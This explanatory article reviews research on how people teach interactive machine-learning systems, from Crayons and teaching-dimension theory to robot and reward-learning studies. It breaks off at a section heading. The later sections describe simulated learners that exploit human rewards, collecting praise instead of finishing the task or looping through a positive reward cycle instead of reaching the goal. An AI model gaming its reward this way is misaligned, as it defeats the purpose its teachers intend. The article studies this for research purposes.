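# The human's role in interactive machine learning

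## What is interactive machine learning, and what does the person do in it?

Interactive machine learning is a way of training a computer system in which a person gives some input, sees the updated system at once, and chooses the next input in response. Machine learning means fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand, and in the interactive kind the person supplies that data a little at a time. The person acts as the teacher and the system as the learner, whether it sorts photographs, steers a robot, plays a game or writes text.

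Much of the early work concerned classifiers, which are models that assign each item to one of several categories. A label is the category a person gives to an example, such as "spam" for an email or "skin" for a pixel in a photograph. Given enough labelled examples, a training algorithm derives a rule for labelling new items.

The NeurIPS workshop *Analysis and Design of Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning* explains one reason to involve a person during training instead of just using a large file of labels. In the problems it addresses, the person cannot write down a loss function, which is a formula that scores how wrong a model's output is. Labelling a large training set may be impractical, or the person's preferences may be only implicit. Training then stops when the result looks good enough to the person, who therefore supplies the standard of success as well as the examples.

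### From meetings to a single sitting

Specialists usually build a machine learning system by collecting the data, choosing the features (the measurable properties the model will use), picking an algorithm, tuning its settings and testing the result. If the result is disappointing, they return to an earlier step. The person who knows the subject, such as a doctor or a biochemist, takes part mostly through these specialists. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), a review that argued for studying the users of learning systems, illustrated the drawback of this arrangement with a project on proteins.

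In 1998, the machine-learning researcher Rich Caruana and his collaborators worked with a group of biochemists to sort proteins by their helical structure, hoping to build a taxonomy. The machine-learning specialists computed a clustering, which divides the proteins into groups of similar ones, and took it to a meeting. The biochemists criticised it, saying for example that two proteins belonged apart or that a group was too small. The specialists then adjusted the measure of similarity to address these complaints and brought a new clustering to the next meeting. According to an earlier draft by Amershi and colleagues, the work took substantially longer than planned because the biochemists could contribute what they knew only through the specialists. The story comes from a talk Caruana gave in 2013, so it is one participant's recollection, and it includes no figures for the delay.

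Caruana responded by moving the criticism into the software. *Semi-supervised Clustering with User Feedback* (Cohn, Caruana and McCallum, 2003) starts from the observation that "it is easier to criticize than to construct". The user browses the groups and objects to a few placements that look wrong, and the program then changes its measure of distance and regroups everything. Later, Caruana, Elhawary and colleagues (2006) had a program compute many reasonable clusterings and group similar ones together, so the user had only a few substantially different ones to look through. The aim was to do in one sitting what had taken a series of meetings.

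Amershi and colleagues drew three properties of an interactive update from cases like this. The update is *rapid*, because the model changes immediately after the input. It is *focused*, because only one aspect of the model changes. It is also *incremental*, because the change is small enough that the new model resembles the old one. In the ordinary workflow, several things change over a long cycle, and the next model can be drastically different from the last. Together, the three properties let someone without training in machine learning connect cause and effect. A teacher who corrects one example and sees one thing change can guess what the correction did, and loses only a few seconds if the guess is wrong.

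### A session with Crayons

Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University introduced the term to human-computer interaction research with their paper *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), which described a loop of training, viewing and correcting. Their tool, Crayons, was for designers who wanted a camera to follow a hand or a laser dot but knew nothing about image processing. In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (2003), Fails and Olsen walked readers through making a hand tracker.

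The designer loads some photographs and creates two "crayons", Skin and Background, each with its own colour. She paints a little of each onto the first photograph, leaving most of it unpainted. Crayons trains a classifier on the painted pixels, then shows how it labels every pixel as a semi-transparent tint over the photograph. In the published example, the first classifier labels too much of the hand as background, so the designer paints more skin where it failed. The second classifier finds most of the hand but also labels some of the background as skin, so she paints Background there, and the third is a working skin classifier. She then turns to the next photograph and corrects any errors there.

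Crayons sorts each pixel with a decision tree, a series of threshold questions (is the red value above this number?). It describes a pixel by about 175 numbers, which are its colour values and sums of those values over squares around it. Fails and Olsen wanted the new classifier on the screen within one to three seconds, and searching for the best threshold on every number was too slow, so they searched only the middle fifth of the values for each one. They wrote that the algorithm learned less well from a given set of examples, but that designers reached a good classifier much faster because they could correct it sooner.

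Five briefly trained users tried Crayons on four tasks, working until the classifier agreed with a careful hand labelling on 98% of pixels. On average they needed 39 seconds for a laser spot and 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin, and the slowest run took seven minutes. For comparison, the developers estimated from their own experience that programming a classifier by hand would take days, weeks or months. Fails and Olsen conceded that five people are too few for statistical significance. Agreement on the training photographs is also weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on new ones. Users who painted a little, checked the result, and painted again finished sooner than those who laboriously added paint between checks. Four of the five said they mainly watched for what the classifier was getting right and wrong.

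Crayons is the standard example of interactive machine learning, yet it fits the three characteristics unevenly. Its updates are rapid, but each round produces a new tree from all the paint so far, and a stroke on the hand can change how the background is classified, as in the second round above. "Focused" and "incremental" are better read as design aims than as requirements that every interactive machine learning system must meet.

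Amershi and colleagues concluded from such cases that the teacher and the system cannot be studied separately. The person's input changes the model, the model's output changes the person's next input, and the final result depends on both. They say in one place that the two influences are difficult to separate, and in another that studying the system in isolation is impossible. The milder claim is easier to defend, since researchers do learn something from testing interactive algorithms with simulated users. Such tests can still miss the effect of a person's corrections. The shortcut Fails and Olsen took with their thresholds looks harmful when judged on a fixed set of examples, but they report from experience, without a controlled comparison, that it helped when a person was there to repair the errors. The system can also influence the teacher's goals, as when students building musical instruments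 with a system called the Wekinator adjusted theirs to what it could learn.

### Who counts as a teacher

Amershi and colleagues limit interactive machine learning to cases where people consciously interact with a learning system to improve it. This includes someone who marks a song as disliked to get better songs, but not a website visitor who does not know that the site adapts to their logged clicks. This distinction matters because people who know they are teaching mean something by each signal, and may change their approach when the system does not respond as they expected.

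Different fields refer to interactive machine learning, or parts of it, as relevance feedback, programming by demonstration or socially guided machine learning. The dissertation *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) instead uses the term for a learner that uses its past observations to decide which data to collect next. *Interactive Training* (2025) distinguishes related terms by who is in control. In active learning, the algorithm is in control and requests labels from people. In interactive machine learning, people can also correct predictions or adjust inputs. In machine teaching, an expert designs the sequence of lessons.

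In 2026, people teach both robots and language models this way. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) models how people decide what to teach robots. Pinhanez (2019) objected in *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts* that retraining a deep-learning system often took days, but a language model responds to a reworded prompt immediately. In the workflow of *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), a person explains why an answer failed, then uses the explanation to revise the prompt and extend a set of tests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers, is a related but slower method, since the people judging do not normally watch the model change.

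### Learners that act and learners that ask

Many learners choose actions and do not sort items at all. In reinforcement learning, the learner is at each moment in some state, such as a robot's position in a room. It takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Training searches for the policy that brings the most reward over time, and the discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The quantity to maximise is

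r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ at 0 only the next reward matters. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps further on still counts for about a third of its face value (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Normally an engineer fixes in advance which events earn reward. In the interactive version a person watches the learner and gives the reward by hand.

In active learning, the algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. It picks them from a pool of unlabelled items by a set criterion, often taking those on which the model is least certain. Learning theory assumes that the labels come from an oracle, an idealised teacher who answers every request correctly, consistently and without tiring. Active learning has reduced the number of labels needed in text classification and object recognition, where, as Amershi and colleagues point out, the oracles are often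 people paid to label over long periods. Cohn and colleagues instead let the user choose the examples. They argued that if the user's idea of similarity is far from the program's starting point, the program will waste many of its requests for labels, and the user would do less work by browsing the data and picking out the errors.

### What a teacher can send

Labels and rewards are only two of the signals in use. The table sets out the main ones.

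| Signal | What it can express | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The category of one item | Why the item belongs there, or that the categories are wrong |
| Demonstration | A whole course of behaviour | Which parts of it mattered, or anything the teacher cannot perform |
| Reward (evaluative feedback) | How good or bad a behaviour was | What to do instead |
| Comparison | Which of two behaviours is better, or whether two items belong together | Whether either behaviour is any good |
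| Correction | A better version of something the learner just did | Whether the better version is the best one |
| Feature | Which properties matter across many cases | The right answer in a particular case |
| Instruction | A goal, a rule or the next step, in words | Anything the learner cannot yet connect to its own actions |

Some of these differences concern how much behaviour the feedback covers. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a demonstration as absolute, because it doesn't refer to anything the learner did, and notes that it usually covers an entire episode, while a correction covers a few steps. Feedback about features applies to an aspect of behaviour in general, while the other kinds mostly apply to single instances. These categories can overlap. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) counts a comparison between two behaviours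 as a form of evaluative feedback that doesn't require the teacher to demonstrate. Instructions have gained the most from language models. For example, *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) cites VAL, a system that uses language models to turn a conversation into a procedure the teacher can edit.

It can be better to ask a person for less informative feedback. For example, a person can say that two documents belong in different groups without having a list of categories. Cohn and colleagues tested this kind of feedback on 125 news articles, 25 from each of five Reuters topics, using a program to simulate the user. Their method reached its best performance with about ten such constraints, while ordinary supervised learners needed three to six times as many labelled examples to reach the same level. They warned that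 the comparison is not quite fair because constraints and labels are different things. Their explanation for the result was that each constraint identifies a current mistake, whereas labels on random examples often confirm what the model already gets right.

### The teacher model

An algorithm must assume something about how a person's signal, such as a reward of +1, relates to what the person wants. This assumption, whether stated or hidden, is the teacher model. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) states its assumptions. It generally takes a demonstration to be optimal by the person's internal standard. It treats a correction as a change Δξ to a stretch of behaviour ξ such that ξ + Δξ is better than ξ. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) mentions the option of giving demonstrated behaviour the highest possible reward. Under that rule, the algorithm would treat even a clumsy demonstration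 as ideal.

The algorithm can also go wrong when the teacher is right. In the program that Cohn and colleagues built, every word has a weight, and the distance between two articles depends on how differently they use the heavily weighted words. When the user separates two articles, the program raises the weights of the words that distinguish them. Its teacher model is therefore that articles the user separates must differ in vocabulary. This is true of most pairs, and the first few constraints improved the clusters sharply. But Reuters files some stories under two topics, and an identical article on Microsoft appears under both business and technology. Separating the two copies is correct by the Reuters filing, but no weighting of words can do it. After roughly 20 constraints, the clusters began to get worse. Cohn and colleagues suspected that the program was pushing its weights to extremes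 to separate such pairs, but left this for later experiments to test. The simulated user took its answers straight from the Reuters topics, so a more careful teacher would not have helped.

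## How much can a good teacher speed up a learner, and how close do ordinary people come?

The choice of examples matters a great deal when a learner can represent what the teacher has in mind, which the clustering program could not do with its duplicate articles. Learning theory quantifies how much this choice matters.

Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1, using example points labelled "above" or "below". The cut-offs still consistent with the examples, called the version space, lie between the highest "below" and the lowest "above". *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares how fast the error falls under three ways of choosing examples. With n random examples, the error is on the order of 1/n. A learner that chooses its own questions can ask about the middle of the version space each time, which brings the error to about 1/2ⁿ,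 so twenty questions reduce the error as much as roughly a million random examples. A teacher who already knows the cut-off needs two examples, one just below it and one just above.

### The shortest possible lesson

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this into a general measure, and their journal version of 1995 is the one most researchers cite. They call a list of labelled examples a teaching sequence for a concept if that concept is the only one in the class that fits the list. The teaching dimension of a class C is the length of the shortest such list for whichever concept in C is hardest to teach:

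TD(C) = max over concepts c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c)

For the cut-offs it is 2. The list has to work for any learner that only uses hypotheses consistent with the examples. Without this condition, the teacher and learner could agree on a code in advance, such as letting the seventh card in the pack stand for "house", and every lesson would take one example.

It also follows from the definition that a learner picking its own questions, as in active learning, cannot learn a concept with fewer examples than the best lesson contains. Suppose the learner is certain of the concept after ten questions. Only one concept fits those questions and their answers, so a teacher could have provided the same ten at the start. The best lesson can be much shorter, because the learner uses questions to find out what the teacher already knows. Finding a cut-off among a thousand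 points by halving takes about ten questions, while a teacher needs only two examples to show it.

Some concepts are slow to teach however good the teacher is. One of Goldman and Kearns's constructions can be pictured as a panel of 100 lamps, where the possible concepts are "every lamp works" and, for each lamp, "every lamp works except this one". To teach that every lamp works, the teacher must show all 100, since each lamp rules out only one alternative. If the learner already knows that one lamp is broken, a single example is enough. The learner's prior assumptions can therefore matter more than the teacher's skill.

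Finding the best lesson can also be hard. Goldman and Kearns showed that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* lists conjunctions among the simple classes for which it is easy. Conjunctions are rules of the form "this and this and this must hold", and they were the first kind of rule that researchers asked ordinary people to teach.

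### Teaching a robot what a house is

*Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010) compared people with the theoretical optimum. The learner, an upper-body humanoid robot called Simon, sat at a table of paper shapes. Each shape had one of four colours, one of three outlines and one of two sizes. The teacher placed one shape above another and told Simon whether the pair was a HOUSE. A pair therefore has six features: the colour, outline and size of each piece. A HOUSE is a pink triangle on top of a square, so three of the features (both sizes and the bottom colour) are irrelevant. Only 16 of the 552 possible pairs qualify.

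The table works through an optimal lesson. "Rules left" is the size of Simon's version space after each example.

| Top piece / bottom piece | Label | Rules left | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pink triangle / large yellow square | House | 64 | Each of the six features either matters or does not, which gives 2⁶ rules |
| Small pink triangle / small green square | House | 8 | Three features changed and it is still a house, so none of the three matters, which leaves 2³ |
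| Large orange triangle / large yellow square | Not a house | 4 | Only the top colour differs from the first example, so every rule that ignores it is wrong |
| Large pink circle / large yellow square | Not a house | 2 | The same reasoning for the top outline |
| Large pink triangle / large yellow circle | Not a house | 1 | The same reasoning for the bottom outline |

The count starts at 64, after the first example, because Cakmak and Thomaz's figure of 576 for the stage before it seems to be a mistake. If a rule can either require a particular value for each feature or ignore that feature, there are (5 × 4 × 3)² = 3,600 possible rules. Their figure is 24 × 24, which is the number of pairs of pieces. The counts after the first example don't depend on it.

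The general bound for this class is min(r + 2, n + 1), where r is the number of relevant features and n is the total number of features. Here that is min(5, 7) = 5. The teacher needs two positive examples to show that the irrelevant features can vary, and one negative example for each relevant feature. If every feature is relevant, none can vary, so one positive example is enough and the total is n + 1.

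Goldman and Kearns proved that no shorter lesson works. If a teacher uses only two negative examples to teach the three properties that define a HOUSE, each example lacks at least one of those properties. Picking one missing property from each example gives a rule with two properties. This rule correctly rejects both examples and accepts every real house, so the learner cannot tell it from the true rule, even though it leaves out the third property.

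A lesson most easily goes wrong in the choice of negative examples. If the teacher changes two relevant features at once after the second example, Simon can discard only the two of the eight rules that mention neither feature. A pair that differs in all three relevant features removes only one rule. Simon therefore learns less from examples that are more obviously not houses.

### What 44 people did

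In the first experiment, 24 people taught Simon the HOUSE concept face to face, with no advice on how to teach. They could give a positive or negative example or ask "is this a house?", and they stopped when they were satisfied or thought Simon had stopped improving. Twenty-two began with a positive example, and the teachers' ratio of positives to negatives was close to the ideal 40 to 60. Most of their positives were informative, but only 2 of the 24 teachers ever gave the best kind, which changes all three irrelevant features together. Only about a third of the negatives halved the version space.

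Six people (25%) had narrowed Simon's possible rules to the single correct one when they stopped. They used an average of 10.7 examples, about twice the optimum, or 19.2 steps including their questions to Simon.

The 25% figure understates how well people taught, because Simon did not need the single correct rule to classify well. It took a majority vote among the remaining rules. After the two best positive examples, all eight rules vote for any real house. A pair that isn't a house can't win a majority, because the rules split four against four if it lacks one relevant property, and it loses the vote if it lacks more. The three negative examples in the optimal lesson only change Simon's answer on the tied pairs from "I don't know" to "no". By this more forgiving standard, 14 of the 24 people succeeded. The majority vote also explains why people stopped early, since when Simon answers almost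 everything correctly, a teacher has trouble finding the one pair that would show it is still unsure.

In the second experiment, 20 people taught a simulated Simon on a screen. They all taught HOUSE first, without advice, and then ICE CREAM (a circle above a yellow triangle) after one of two prompts. Cakmak and Thomaz asked ten people to use as few examples and questions as possible. They gave the other ten the optimal strategy in plain words: show an ice cream, change everything that doesn't matter and show another, then change each property that matters, one at a time, so that each new example differs from an ice cream in only that property.

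| | Real robot, no prompt | Simulated robot, no prompt | Asked to be efficient | Given the strategy | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the single correct rule | 6 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | |
| Reached perfect classification | 14 of 24 | 18 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | |
| Examples needed for perfect classification | 6.9 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2 |
| The same, counting questions | 10.9 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 3.1 | 2 |
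| Rules left at the end | 6.6 | 2.1 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 1 |

Asking people to be efficient did not improve their examples much. They mainly stopped sooner, and left Simon with more rules than before. Giving people the strategy did change how they taught. Seven of the ten gave the best kind of positive example, and they reached perfect classification in far fewer steps than the efficiency group. They spent longer thinking about each step (18 seconds compared with 11), but the estimated total time still fell from about 80 seconds to 56.

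Even so, only one of the ten finished in five examples, and the problem was the negative examples. People understood that a negative should differ from an ice cream in one property, but they kept changing the same property to new values. After showing that a green triangle at the bottom spoils the ice cream, for example, they would show an orange one. By then every remaining rule already requires yellow, so the orange triangle eliminates none of them. About a third of the examples from this group were negatives that gave Simon no new information. The phrase "change the properties that matter one-by-one" allows this reading, so the wording may be partly to blame.

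The groups were small, and everyone taught ICE CREAM second, so some of the gain over the first lesson could come from practice. The comparison between the two prompts does not have this problem, because both groups had practised equally. Cakmak and Thomaz concluded that the teacher should supply the positive examples and the learner should ask about the negatives, although people tire of learners that ask too much. They later proposed giving teachers such guidance more generally, with instructions taken from teaching algorithms or rules of thumb.

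### Where people start

The measured shortfall depends on the learner. Simon used one particular algorithm, and the people teaching it did not know which. In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu suggested that some teaching that looks poor is sensible if the teacher has a different learner in mind.

Researchers asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first laid out photographs of objects along a ruler, from a building at one end to a toothbrush at the other, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. Then they held up photographs to the robot one at a time, using as few as they felt necessary. The participants did not know that the robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing.

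This is the cut-off problem again, so the shortest lesson consists of the two cards on either side of the boundary. Nobody started with those cards. Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with something else. Most said, when asked why, that they wanted to start with clear examples. The average lesson used about eight cards.

From there, fourteen people alternated between the two ends and worked inwards, which fits a principle called curriculum learning, in which the teacher shows easy cases first and hard ones later. Another fourteen moved along the ruler in one direction. Three showed only graspable objects, and all three were in the group that was free to explain in ordinary language. Khan and colleagues wrote that human teachers follow the curriculum principle, but fewer than half of these people followed it for the whole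 lesson. There is stronger evidence that people prefer to start at an extreme.

Their explanation is that the two boundary cards are the best lesson only for a learner that already knows which property matters. A real object has many properties, such as colour, age and price, and a learner might fix on any of them. Suppose it picks at random among all single-property rules that fit the examples so far. A rule about a wrong property is no better than a coin toss. If the teacher's positive example lies at position a on the right scale and the negative at b, the learner's expected error is

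R = [(½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

where the true cut-off is ½ and c is the total room left for rules about wrong properties. The error is smallest at a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1)/2, with b = 1 − a. When c is 0 this gives a = ½, right at the boundary. With ten properties c starts at about 3 and the best a is 0.94, close to the extreme. Placing the first two cards far apart leaves many slightly wrong rules about the right property, and so makes it likelier that the learner picks one of those than a useless rule about colour.

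Wrong properties drop out as the lesson goes on, because the cards become less and less likely to line up by colour or price as well. With ten properties and alternating labels, the best positive example under the formulas is at about 0.70 by the third pair. The optimal lesson therefore starts at the ends and moves inwards, as the fourteen alternating teachers did.

Khan and colleagues built this account after seeing the data, and they had to leave the number of properties open when they compared its curves with people's lessons. Their account predicts that people should start at the boundary when the objects have no irrelevant properties. Testing this could prove the account wrong, but they left that experiment for later. The account does establish that a teacher can look wasteful by the teaching dimension and still be doing the best thing for a learner that is unsure what the lesson is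 about.

### Whether practice helps

The promise of interactive machine learning is that people who have a mistaken idea of the learner should be able to correct their teaching by watching it. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person saw a map with regions in three colours and taught the computer where the colours were by clicking on eight points. After every click, the screen showed the learner's accuracy and its current boundaries as black lines. Participants did a warm-up and then twelve maps, without being told how the learner worked.

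Half of them taught a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each pixel the colour of the closest click. The others taught a decision tree, the kind of model that Crayons used. For comparison, the researchers simulated teachers who clicked at random.

People teaching the nearest-neighbour learner did no better than random clicking on the first map, but they beat it from the second map on, and their lead grew. People teaching the decision tree beat random clicking from the start, but their lead did not clearly grow. When the screen did not keep earlier clicks visible, people teaching the nearest-neighbour learner did not beat random clicking until the seventh map. Göpfert and colleagues suggest that seeing the clicks helps because a nearest-neighbour model consists only of them, while the link between a click and a decision tree's rules is less direct.

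The effects are small. The two groups also saw different maps, because the researchers drew each map with the same kind of classifier that would later learn it, to make sure a perfect score was possible. They subtracted the random-clicking score to adjust for this, but that corrects only for the maps' average difficulty, not for how easy they are to read. The gain from visible clicks is easier to interpret, since it compares people teaching the same learner on the same maps.

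Practice had no measurable effect in a more realistic task. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2020), 100 people, nearly all without expertise in machine learning, used their phones to train an image recogniser. Each person chose three similar objects, such as spice jars, and took 30 photographs of each object. Participants were told that the recogniser should work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone". The learner was a neural network already trained on a large collection of images, and the new photographs changed only its last layer.

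Most people (77) varied their photographs in some way, usually by distance or viewpoint. Only 39 changed the background and 19 the lighting, and 11 varied all four. Of those 77, 47 varied their photographs for only one or two of the three objects. The other 23 people took photographs that were all alike. Some of them thought they should, including one who had tried to be "consistent". Several people assumed the recogniser would read the labels on the packaging, and four trained it on the contents too, such as loose cinnamon.

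People then tested the recogniser on new photographs of their own and tried training a second time, with a bonus offered for doing better. The average F-score, an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, went from 0.746 to 0.749. The only significant change in their teaching was that fewer people varied the background.

The tests help to explain this. Thirty people did not vary their test photographs, so they never found out whether the recogniser worked elsewhere. Twenty-two said they would change nothing, and their recognisers scored 0.98, but on photographs those same people had taken. Hong and colleagues had no common test set, because everyone had different objects, so a high score could mean either a good recogniser or an easy test. The map teachers saw every error on the screen after each click. That may be why they improved, although they also had twelve attempts and a far simpler task.

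### From paper houses to large models

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of an optimal lesson to learners that act. The version space now contains reward functions, each a weighting of features such as distance to a goal or contact with lava. When the teacher prefers one course of behaviour to another, the learner discards every weighting that ranks them the other way round.

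In a small grid world with five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most, because the learner treats one demonstration as better than many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best, since a teacher can compare any two behaviours, including two bad ones. Larian and colleagues also proved that some uncertainty can remain however much feedback the teacher gives in a single environment. For instance, feedback in a layout without lava cannot show how bad lava is. Their algorithm therefore chooses informative layouts first and then the feedback within them. In 6 × 6 grids, the rewards learned this way led to optimal behaviour on layouts the learner had never seen, while those learned from the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did not.

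The teacher in these experiments was a program that knew the true reward and made no mistakes. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work. Their result gives a target for human teachers of reward-learning systems but does not show how close people come to it.

For large models, we don't know the minimum number of examples a teacher needs, so we can't say whether people use twice as many as necessary. Finding that minimum requires a known class of concepts and a teacher whose idea of the concept doesn't change. Even when the class is known, teaching a concept exactly can take an impractical number of examples. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proved that the teaching dimension can grow exponentially for reasonably short formulas built from "and" and "or". This is a worst-case result for perfect identification, so it doesn't show that useful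 teaching is impossible, but the factor of two from Simon's table shouldn't be extended to other settings.

Theory treats all the hypotheses in the version space alike, but a pre-trained model, such as a network trained on millions of images, strongly favours some over others. It may need no examples to learn a point that Simon had to learn from a negative example, and several to learn a point the teacher thinks obvious. The study by Hong and colleagues, which used photographs, comes closest to this situation, and people again favoured clear, typical views and seldom tested the difficult cases. Because these habits come from the teacher, they are more likely than any of the numbers to carry over to language models, but none of these experiments trained a language model.

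Language also changes the teacher's task. The people who taught ICE CREAM had the rule in words but had difficulty turning it into examples for a robot that could not understand sentences. A learner that understands "a circle above a yellow triangle" does not need those examples. Examples are still useful when teachers can recognise what they want but cannot state it as a rule. In those cases, nobody can write down the concept to calculate the best lesson either.

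## What do people mean when they reward or punish a learner?

Calling a pair of shapes a "house" is either right or wrong, so researchers can work out how good a teacher's examples were. Rewards are harder to check, because a teacher who gives a learner +1 may be judging what it just did or hinting at what it should do next. Whichever the teacher meant, a standard reinforcement learner credits the reward to the action it has just taken and tries to collect as much reward as possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested whether people use rewards in a way that fits this design.

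### Teaching Sophie to bake a cake

Eighteen people played Sophie's Kitchen, a video game in which they trained a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie stood between a shelf, a table and an oven, and could turn left or right, pick things up, put them down or use one thing on another. The recipe was to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, automatically gave Sophie a reward of −1 and restarted the task.

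Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The score estimates how much reward will follow, and the learner updates it after every step:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best Q in the next state)

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the score. Sophie's α was 0.3 and its γ was 0.75. The reward changes the score of the action Sophie has just taken, and the formula has no term for a message about the next action.

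Players gave rewards by dragging a bar up into green (as far as +1) or down into red (as far as −1). They could click on an object while dragging to show that the reward was about that object. The algorithm ignored the object, and the researchers recorded these clicks only to find out what players meant. The researchers told players to give Sophie feedback and explained that players could not tell her what to do. Seventeen of the 18 players successfully taught the task.

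If players had meant their clicks on objects as feedback, they would have clicked on whatever Sophie had just used, but for eight of the 18, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned that object. Rewards for the empty bowl or tray were clearer evidence. Thomaz and colleagues reasoned that rewarding either one while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie could only be a hint to pick it up, and 15 of the 18 players did this. Q-learning credits such a hint to Sophie's previous action, which might have been putting down the wrong object.

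The count of 15 includes anyone who did this even once. The game also invited players to point at things but forbade instructions, so players who wanted to give an instruction could only use the reward bar. The result is good evidence that people want to guide a learner, but we can't infer from it how often they would use rewards as guidance in a different interface.

### Why people reward more than they punish

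On average, 69.8% of each player's feedback was positive. Most players gave more rewards than punishments even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly. Sophie's improvement, which Thomaz and colleagues first suspected was the cause, therefore can't fully explain the imbalance. Researchers call this tendency positive bias, and it can lead a learner that maximises reward to collect praise instead of finishing the task.

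Thomaz and colleagues offered two explanations. Players may have treated Sophie as a social partner that needed encouragement, and felt bad about punishing it. Several said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Alternatively, players may have stopped punishing Sophie because punishment seemed to have no effect, since a Q-learner does not visibly react to a reward of −1.

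The original study cannot distinguish between these two explanations, but they lead to different predictions. If players stop punishing because nothing happens, they should punish a robot that visibly responds more often. Thomaz and colleagues planned a version in which Sophie would undo its last action after negative feedback where possible, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up. If players are trying to motivate Sophie, giving them a separate way to encourage it, which Thomaz and colleagues also planned, should reduce the surplus praise in the reward signal.

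### How teachers changed during the game

Players gave feedback increasingly often over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected them to give less as the novelty wore off. Players averaged 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session, and by the third quarter many were giving about one reward per action.

The researchers attributed this to a change in the players' mental model of how Sophie worked. Players said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie showed no immediate response. Many described a learner that improved in sudden jumps. A Q-learner looks this way from outside because what it has learned often shows only when it starts again after a failure. Many players also tried object rewards early on but later dropped them after noticing, correctly, that these worked no differently from ordinary rewards.

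The evidence for the changing mental model comes from interviews, and Thomaz and colleagues call it anecdotal. Feedback could also have increased because Sophie was doing more things worth praising. Either way, the increase comes at a bad time for Q-learning, which benefits more from rewards early in training than later.

### Giving guidance its own button

Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) derived three changes to the learner from this research: a channel for guidance, behaviour that reveals more of what the learner is doing, and a response to errors. In the new version of the game, players gave guidance with the right mouse button and still gave feedback with the left. If a player right-clicked an object before Sophie acted, Sophie tried to choose an action that involved that object.

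In a follow-up paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) tested the guidance channel in a second user study and reported significant improvements on several measures of learning. The channel may help because it lets people give hints without using the reward signal, and because it narrows the choice at each step, so Sophie has fewer useless actions to try. Narrowing the choice would help even if nobody had misused the reward bar, so the improvement alone does not show how much harm the misplaced hints had done.

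### Incentive or message?

The players who rewarded an empty bowl were using reward to communicate. Mark Ho, a psychologist then at Brown University, and his co-authors asked whether people do this even when they react to an action the learner has just taken.

Researchers have compared two hypotheses about what people mean by rewards. Under *feedback as reinforcement*, a teacher expects the learner to want the reward and to do whatever brings more of it. For example, a dog goes into the house because that is how it gets biscuits. Under *feedback as communication*, the teacher expects the learner to treat the reward as a sign that the action was correct, and to work out what the teacher wants.

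In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argued on theoretical grounds that people learn from praise as a form of communication. Suppose a mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences, and the student keeps writing them long after the mentor has stopped reading. A learner that cared only about praise should stop, just as an animal stops visiting a place that no longer has food. The argument concerns how people learn from praise, so a separate test was needed to find out what people intend when they give it.

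In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) used a virtual garden of 3 × 3 tiles. A dog starts at the bottom left and should go up two tiles and then right two tiles to reach the house at the top right. It must avoid the four tiles at the bottom right, which are flower beds.

Suppose the teacher gives +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one. The direct route earns four rewards and ends the task. But the dog could also go up, up and right, then down into the flowers, down again, and left to where it started. If leaving the flowers counts as correct, this loop earns +1, +1, +1, −1, −1 and +1, a total of 2, and the dog can repeat it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route is worth 3.44 and endless looping is worth 4.09. A dog that maximises reward therefore never goes home, although the same feedback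 would teach the correct route to a dog that takes +1 to mean "that was right".

Ho and colleagues call this kind of loop a positive reward cycle. Teachers who mean their rewards as incentives should reward the early steps less or punish detours more, either to avoid these cycles or to remove them once the dog exploits them. Teachers who mean their rewards as messages have no reason to avoid or remove the cycles.

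### Training virtual dogs

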